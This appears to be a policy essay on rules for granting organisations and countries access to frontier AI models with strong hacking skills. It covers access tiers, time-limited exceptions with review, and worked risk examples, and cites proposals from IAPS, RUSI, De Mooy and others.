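Criteria for countries are easy to apply but ignore most of the relevant differences. Criteria for organisations are the most precise, because two companies in the same city can have very different security. Criteria for uses are harder to enforce. A developer can see what people ask a hosted model to do, but the same request may come from a tester or a thief. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* combines criteria for organisations and uses, and adds a log of each use so that someone is accountable for it.

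A criterion applied to countries can still require them to meet a standard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests allowing states to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. This resembles the comparable-controls test in AUKUS, except that the agency, rather than the supplier, would judge whether a state qualifies.

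The proposals give little detail on how an organisation earns more access. *Asymmetry by Design* allows for admitting more defenders as existing flaws are repaired and the defenders mature, but it sets no fixed period of good conduct for promotion. Cloud services already have a form of automatic promotion. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ordinary usage tiers have published thresholds of $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000 paid. Those thresholds are clear and uniform, but they measure spending. A security equivalent might move a user up after a successful audit and a year without a breach.

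Developers need to be able to cut off a stolen account within minutes, but customers such as allied hospitals need to know that they won't lose access because of a trade dispute. The allied framework would allow access to be revoked only in emergencies. That could work if a suspension took effect immediately and ended automatically unless the developer or government justified it to a reviewer within, say, two weeks.

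### Three applicants under three rules

In this invented example, a developer releases a model with strong hacking skills in stages: at launch, after three months and after six. An outside assessor scores each applicant's security from 0 to 100, and the pass mark is 75.

An allied country's cyber agency scores 55 and needs six months to reach 75. A power operator in a non-allied country scores 85. A large domestic bank scores 80.

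Under a uniform threshold, any applicant who scores at least 75 on the security test gets access. The country-first rule has no security test and admits domestic organisations at launch, allies after three months and others after six. The last rule keeps the threshold but lets officials admit an important applicant who falls below it for three months under supervision. They can renew the exception once, if the applicant has reached 65 by then and a reviewer outside their office agrees.

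| Applicant | Uniform threshold | Country-first rule | Threshold with exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allied agency (55) | After six months | After three months | At launch under supervision, fully after six months |
| Non-allied power operator (85) | At launch | After six months | At launch |
| Domestic bank (80) | At launch | At launch | At launch |

The bank gets access at launch under every rule, so the choice of rule affects only the two foreign applicants. Under the country-first rule, the applicant with the best security waits longest, and the one with the worst security gets full access before it has finished its repairs.

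Suppose that, until the agency reaches the pass mark, full access carries a 1% chance of a leak each month and supervised access a 0.3% chance. Under the country-first rule, the agency has three months of full access before it reaches the mark, with about a 3% chance of a leak. Under the exception, it has six months of supervised access, with about a 1.8% chance. The exception therefore gives the agency help three months sooner than the country-first rule, and at a lower risk. But if poor supervision raises the monthly chance above about 0.5%, the exception becomes riskier. The uniform threshold avoids both risks but leaves the agency without the model for six months.

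The power operator's score may be misleading, because its government could order staff to hand over their access. A good threshold would include a check for that danger, as IAPS does when it looks at ownership and ties to adversaries. The operator might fail that check, but on evidence about its own position, whereas the country-first rule would have delayed it regardless of that evidence.

If the agency scores only 60 after three months, the exception should end, but officials will be reluctant to cut off an ally, particularly during a crisis. Ending access would be easier for them if the agency had a fallback, such as having the developer scan the agency's networks and report the flaws.

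### Exceptions with a reason, safeguards, an expiry date and a reviewer

The exception in the example has four terms: officials state why the applicant gets it, the applicant accepts extra safeguards, access expires unless someone renews it, and someone who didn't grant the exception reviews it. The proposals contain most of these terms in some form, but usually for another purpose.

De Mooy's proposal comes closest on reasons and review. Officials would have to explain their decisions in writing, and another authority would hear appeals. However, these duties protect developers from unjustified restrictions. Nobody would appeal against an exception that favours an ally, so it would escape scrutiny unless the reviewer had to examine it automatically. She also proposes a public log of waivers of the government's duty to report, which could easily cover waivers of the entry criteria too.

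The IAPS report and the allied framework both include extra safeguards. The report lets a developer admit riskier users to a secure environment under supervision, and the framework imposes security duties. RUSI applies long-established principles of information security in asking for access to be time-bound and proportionate. It also objects to using "trusted partner", a political label, in place of a technical level of access. An exception would be harder to hide behind that label if it had to state which requirement was not met.

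Under De Mooy's rule, a product is released if officials do not act by the deadline, so the government cannot delay it indefinitely. Access granted as an exception should instead end if officials do not act, because otherwise a temporary favour becomes permanent once people stop paying attention. The time-limited US chip approval for the Emirati company G42 already works this way.

Renewing an exception for an ally should depend on the ally's progress toward the requirement it has not met. An expiry date alone is not enough, because the ally will probably be just as important when the exception runs out, so the original reason will still apply. Some cases should allow no exception. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sets a capability boundary above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules.

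The outside-regulator proposal doesn't define exceptions, and neither does Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's proposal for a federal task force. The same is true of the "trusted partners" scheme that representatives of several G7 countries raised with the US commerce secretary in June. According to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*, the scheme would let allied nations or companies access the most advanced American models. If being an ally is the entry requirement, an ally that falls short of other criteria doesn't need an exception, and nobody has to record the shortfall.

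### Objections to published criteria

Applicants can game published criteria, which matters more for some criteria than others. A company that installs better login controls and passes a demanding audit just to qualify has still become more secure. A written AI policy or a stated purpose is much easier to fake. The IAPS report suggests checking incident histories, outside audits, certificates and references, which helps, although some certificates depend more on paperwork than on practice.

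Gaming is a bigger problem for thresholds that decide which models need review. De Mooy notes that a developer can keep a model's training just under a computing limit, or add dangerous skills afterwards with little extra computing. She would use published numbers, which officials could update, as a first screen, and then test what the model can do.

Another objection is that the most useful threat information is secret. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence among the things no private company can replicate, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the government should lead partly because developers have a limited view of threats. But the rules can still be public. Export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as encryption key length, with classified methods of assessment. If intelligence shows that spies have compromised an applicant,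 officials can withhold the details from the applicant and give them to a reviewer with a security clearance. The applicant would still be at a disadvantage, since it couldn't rebut evidence it hadn't seen.

Slow reviews could waste the head start that restricted access is meant to provide. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites an AISI finding that two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. A six-month access review would use up most or all of that lead, while a two-week review would leave most of it. Anthropic already aims for two weeks when reviewing testers who want to use its Mythos models offensively.

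Writing the standards may take longer than applying them. RUSI accepts this and suggests publishing basic criteria and a shared vocabulary first, then formal standards. One precedent is how security researchers report software flaws privately and give the owner time to repair them. Aspen Digital says this practice grew out of painful experience rather than theory, and wants a similar one for early access to AI models.

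An international body might be captured by powerful members or unable to agree. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) mentions an oversight committee like the IAEA as a possible answer to American and Chinese dominance, but says the political climate is more favourable to an arms race. Because the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires consensus, it has gone a decade without deciding on India's application. Published criteria don't solve this problem by themselves. The group has had detailed lists of criteria to consider since Goldschmidt's in 2011 and hasn't adopted one.

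A deadlock does less damage if the international body only writes the criteria and national authorities apply them. If its members can't agree on a revision, the old criteria stay in force and applicants can still get access. However, each government may interpret the criteria in favour of its friends. National and industry bodies can also be captured. RAND outlines several ways to certify AI developers' security, including government enforcement and an industry consortium, and either could be adapted to certify users. A consortium would know the technology well but would have a reason to go easy on its members' best customers. But RUSI argues that a shared standard would help companies resist political pressure that each now faces alone.

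Some critics doubt that restricting access is the right priority. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that finding and patching flaws is a better strategy than tiering access to the leading tools. Ferren would give the tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers also got them. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) takes the middle position that controlled access may gain time but is unlikely to last.

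These are good reasons to keep restrictions short but weaker reasons to have none, because maintainers need time to write and test patches. Supporters of differential access agree that entry to a programme isn't enough. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A hospital that can't afford it, or can't take its systems offline for repairs, gains little from meeting the criteria.

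### What has been tried

Structured access is now ordinary practice for closed models, which companies sell as hosted services. Developers have also tried parts of differential access. In 2025 IAPS proposed a "rapid response force" in which developers would work with companies such as Apple and CrowdStrike to repair widely used software. Both companies became Glasswing launch partners a year later, though that doesn't show that Anthropic was following the proposal. Anthropic's and OpenAI's verification programmes have since added published requirements and tiers.

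Country-based access exists in practice too. OpenAI's *Government national security partnerships* lists cyber partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, and with EU institutions such as ENISA. The company describes them as trusted access, but a list of partners doesn't show what another country would have to do to join.

The independent regulator, De Mooy's appeals, the allied framework with reciprocal duties and international certification for chip imports are all still proposals. In July the European Commission adopted an action plan that aims to create "structured mechanisms for secure access", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, but the plan is still some way from a working procedure. For outside evaluators, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz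 and Cuthbert, 2026) offers a matrix that relates kinds of access to their security risks. A developer could use it without waiting for legislation.

Even the schemes in operation are hard to judge from outside. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that external researchers had no access to Mythos. Researchers also can't compare the organisations that got access with similar ones that didn't, because Anthropic kept many participants' names secret. That comparison would be the most direct way to find out whether the selection criteria picked the defenders who gained most.
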